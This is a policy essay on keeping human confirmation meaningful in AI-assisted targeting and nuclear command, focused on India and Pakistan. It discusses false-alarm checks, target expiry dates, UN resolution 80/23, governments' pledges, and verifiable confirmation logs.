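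Petrov's reasoning would not work well for India and Pakistan. He took several minutes over it, while the supposed missiles needed about half an hour to arrive. On the shortest South Asian routes, they would have landed before he finished. A small number of missiles would also be weaker evidence of a false alarm. Five missiles made no sense as an American first strike on the Soviet Union, but a single missile crossing the Indian border could be a stray, as in 2022, a conventional attack, or a first nuclear shot meant as a warning. An officer in Punjab would instead need to know whether a notified test is under way, whether another radar has the same track, and whether one of the base's own helicopters is returning. Much of this information can be given to the officer beforehand.

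It would also be a mistake for a safety system to rely on officers judging as well as Petrov did. He is famous because he was right, but an officer with the same freedom and equally scant evidence could dismiss a real attack. Permission to refuse helps most when the officer also has some way to check the warning.

### Stronger forms of confirmation

Requiring two people to agree is the oldest remedy. Nuclear forces use it mainly to stop one person from acting alone, not to stop two people from believing the same false alarm. If two officers each wrongly approve half of the false alarms, and they judge independently, a quarter get through. If the second officer agrees with the first nine times in ten, 45% get through, only slightly fewer than with one officer. In the cockpit experiments, too, a second crew member did not reliably reduce errors. A second person is more useful if the two sit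 in different places and see different things. At Srinagar, the obvious second person was an air traffic controller.

A second sensor of a different kind is a better check, because its mistakes have different causes. India's air-defence network already provides some of this cross-checking for aircraft and drones. Without warning satellites, requiring an independent sensor to confirm a ballistic missile would often mean waiting for it to land. That is a good rule for nuclear retaliation, but it is useless for interceptors, which have to hit the missile before it lands.

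Commanders could also require officers to choose a reason from a short list before approving. At least one entry would have to name evidence from outside the aid, such as "no friendly aircraft in the area, controller confirms". Choosing might take five seconds, which matters little to an officer reviewing tomorrow's targets but is more than a quarter of an 18-second window. Officers will learn to click the first entry without reading it, so someone has to compare the stated reasons with what was on their screens.

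Most of the difficulty comes from applying one rule to very different acts. Holding fire for a minute may cost an airfield, whereas striking a missile unit a minute later usually costs little. Separate rules might look like this:

| Act | Time available | What a person must do first | If nobody does it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire an interceptor over one's own territory | Seconds | Approve, after a check for friendly aircraft | Follow an order set that day: hold in peacetime, possibly fire in war |
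| Strike a mobile launcher | Minutes to hours | Obtain a recent second source and check the list of barred targets | No strike |
| Strike a fixed site | Days | Obtain a recent image, legal review and the same list | No strike |
| Raise nuclear readiness or retaliate | Hours, if forces can survive | Establish what has exploded, and consult the political leadership | No step |

The first row allows something close to automatic fire in war, which will worry many readers. Its worst likely result is the destruction of a friendly or civilian aircraft. That would be terrible, but restricting routes or closing airspace can make it less likely. The last row guards against something much worse, and no physical constraint forces a quick decision there.

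Human confirmation may be most useful months before a crisis, when officials have time to argue and could decide which targets no aid may propose. The nuclear installations on the lists that India and Pakistan exchange every year are easy to exclude. Schools, hospitals and dams are also easy in principle, provided that someone keeps their locations up to date. The hard cases are headquarters shared by nuclear and conventional forces, and dual-capable launchers. If India barred every launcher that might have a nuclear role, it would give up some targets it badly wants in a conventional war, and Pakistan could park ordinary missiles among the protected ones if it learned the rule. India could keep the list secret, or require the prime minister's approval for such targets where a complete ban would rule out too many. Either way, the officer on duty would not have to work out during a crisis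 whether a target has a nuclear role.

### Confirmation at high tempo in the war with Iran

The 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran is the largest recent example of human approval combined with fast targeting aids. Admiral Cooper said that people still decided what to shoot, but that does not establish how long each decision took or what the person looked at.

A smaller staff has less time to check each target. Suppose a staff has to approve 1,000 targets a day and everyone works 12 hours. Two thousand people could spend a combined 24 hours on each target. Twenty people, the team size that was reportedly sufficient with Maven, could spend about 14 minutes on each if they did nothing else. Software may have done some of the checking that people used to do, but a staff cut by 99% has far fewer people who might notice something odd.

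Outdated information reportedly led to the American strike on the school in Minab, but this does not establish that an AI aid chose the target. Old entries in target databases led to deadly strikes in earlier wars without any machine learning. To show that an aid was responsible, investigators would need records of who or what proposed the site, whether software had ranked it, and what the approving officer saw.

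The case is relevant whether or not an aid was involved. If the database listed the site as a military building, a person checking the proposed strike against it would have found a match, and the approval step would have worked as designed. Only a source outside the database, such as a recent photograph or a person who knew the town, could have revealed the school.

One remedy is to give every target an expiry date. An entry would drop off the list if nobody had checked it against a new image in, say, 60 days, and would return once somebody did. This is simple to program, and it puts the burden of checking on those who want to strike. It would matter in South Asia, where the Indian Army's model learned from 26 years of recorded signals and a building that housed an ordinary artillery unit in 2015 may now hold something with a nuclear role. Expiry dates would slow a campaign, and a commander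 under pressure would be tempted to extend them all at once.

### Resolution 80/23

Most government promises concern a narrower matter, the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it was the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject.

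The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints the four operative paragraphs. The first demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, with or without AI. The second urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and state that the systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. The fourth put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. None of this is legally binding. The second paragraph also may not apply to India and Pakistan, because in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither has joined, "nuclear-weapon State" means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

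The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. India, Pakistan and China abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records 8 votes against and 44 abstentions even on the paragraph that only scheduled another discussion.

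In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025), India's delegate said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". India still abstained because it thought that the subject needed more discussion, that states did not yet agree on what the main concepts meant, and that AI might improve nuclear command and control. It also did not want a whole technology stigmatised.

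An analysis by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the other governments' reasons. Pakistan objected that the resolution did not cover the full range of nuclear risks from AI, since some of them arise outside NC3. It also said that the text did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and how much they disclose about them. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up.

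Some of these objections have merit. Switzerland, which has no nuclear weapons and voted in favour, raised a few of them too. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate wanted the text to say more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and what human control means for nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it saw both risks and opportunities. Egypt, by contrast, complained that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition in order to win over nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

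Pakistan's first objection, that the resolution is too narrow, is the most interesting for this subject. If Pakistan had in mind the conventional aids that an adversary might use to find its missiles, it was asking for a wider rule, and the resolution's supporters could propose one. But objecting that a text is too narrow is also an easy way to avoid accepting what it does cover.

### What each government has promised

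| Government | Position on human control | Vote on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Humans would decide on nuclear use | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Has not signalled support for autonomous nuclear decisions | Abstained |
| China | Agreed with the United States in 2024 on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| United States | The 2024 agreement with China, and a 2022 pledge with Britain and France | Against |
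| Britain and France | The 2022 pledge | Against |

The 2022 pledge goes further than the others. In it, the three Western powers promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warning and intelligence that a leader relies on, whereas the 2024 agreement covers only the decision. But the 2022 pledge still requires only that a person be involved, and someone who presses a key after three seconds would meet that requirement.

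India returned to the subject in a 2026 statement at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, compares the statement with the resolution and finds the same basic conviction in both, that human judgement must stay at the centre of nuclear decisions. India and the resolution's sponsors therefore disagree more about who may write the rules, and how much the rules should assume about AI, than about whether a machine should launch nuclear weapons.

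Two Indian analysts, Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat, see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon. They write in ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) that political leaders keep tight control of the weapons and that India's military AI is still at an early stage. In October 2025, India told the UN that human judgement and oversight are essential in military uses of AI generally. Patil and Rawat nevertheless warn against "doctrinal rigidity" and want India to upgrade its nuclear command systems as its rivals adopt AI. India could change its current policy without breaking any commitment.

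States issued more declarations in late 2026 but made little progress. In November, talks on autonomous weapons ended in a weakened agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

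### Conventional aids and the nuclear promise

Suppose an Indian targeting aid proposes a strike on a Pakistani missile unit in Punjab. An officer approves it, and the unit turns out to have a nuclear role. Pakistan's leaders conclude that India has begun to destroy their arsenal, and they order warheads out of storage. Humans made every decision, and neither government breached the promises in the table or the first paragraph of resolution 80/23.

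The promises miss this case because they cover nuclear systems but not conventional ones. The Indian Army's ECAS, an intelligence tool, and the networks that connect air-defence guns and missiles are both conventional, but their output could shape what a nuclear-armed government or its rival believes about an attack. RSIS counts "situational awareness" among the functions of NC3. Under that broad reading, the resolution would cover a radar that also informs the nuclear leadership. India and Pakistan would probably read the resolution more narrowly, since the broad reading would cover much of their air defence.

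A second resolution, adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5, deals with military AI in general. *India's Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, records that India voted for it but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. The resolution set up further exchanges of views in Geneva, which could cover targeting aids near nuclear forces, but it contains no demand for human control comparable to the one in 80/23. The United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, voted against this one. Klare reports that it feared a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology".

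A regional agreement would fit the problem better but looks unlikely for now. In November 2026, a UN committee voted 180 to 2 for a text on regional conventional arms control that Pakistan had put forward with Belarus. India and Israel voted against it, and India cited cross-border security concerns, as The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports.

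Even for nuclear systems, a state can pledge that a human will make the final decision and still rely heavily on software to prepare it. A president could, for example, choose freely among four options without knowing that software had discarded a fifth. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as having said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret large amounts of data. Kimball worries that the speed this allows may weaken oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them.

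### Whether a rival could check

Arms inspectors cannot verify human judgement the way they can count launchers. A visitor to a command post might see an officer at a desk with a key to turn, but would not learn whether the officer ever refuses. The software could also change an hour after the visit. A thorough inspection would require access to the code, the data and the links between systems, and anyone with that access would also learn how to deceive or disable the systems. No nuclear-armed state is likely to grant it to its main enemy.

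A battery's behaviour can provide a little evidence that nobody checked a target, but not that somebody did. If it fires two seconds after a target appears, no person can have checked anything. If it fires after a minute, a person may have been checking, or the software may have been slow.

A state could make its records harder to falsify without revealing them. Each day it could publish a hash of its confirmation log, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. After an accident, the state could show the other side the relevant entry, together with a few intermediate hashes that prove it belonged to the file and that nobody had rewritten it since. If India had done this in 2022, it could have backed up its account of the stray BrahMos with a record made before anyone knew it would be needed. The method cannot show that the entry was true when someone wrote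 it, or that there is no second, unpublished log. It would still be better than India's explanation, which changed from a technical malfunction in March to human error in August.

A government gains almost nothing by secretly letting software launch nuclear weapons, and risks its own destruction, so a promise not to do so is believable without inspectors. That may be why so many governments are willing to make it. A promise to slow down conventional targeting near nuclear forces is harder to trust. It would put the side keeping it at some disadvantage in every battle, cheating would be hard to detect, and each side would suspect the other of it. Such a rule would have to be worth keeping even if the neighbour broke it. Expiry dates on targets, a list of barred sites and a ban on nuclear steps before impact probably meet that standard, since each also protects a government from its own mistakes.
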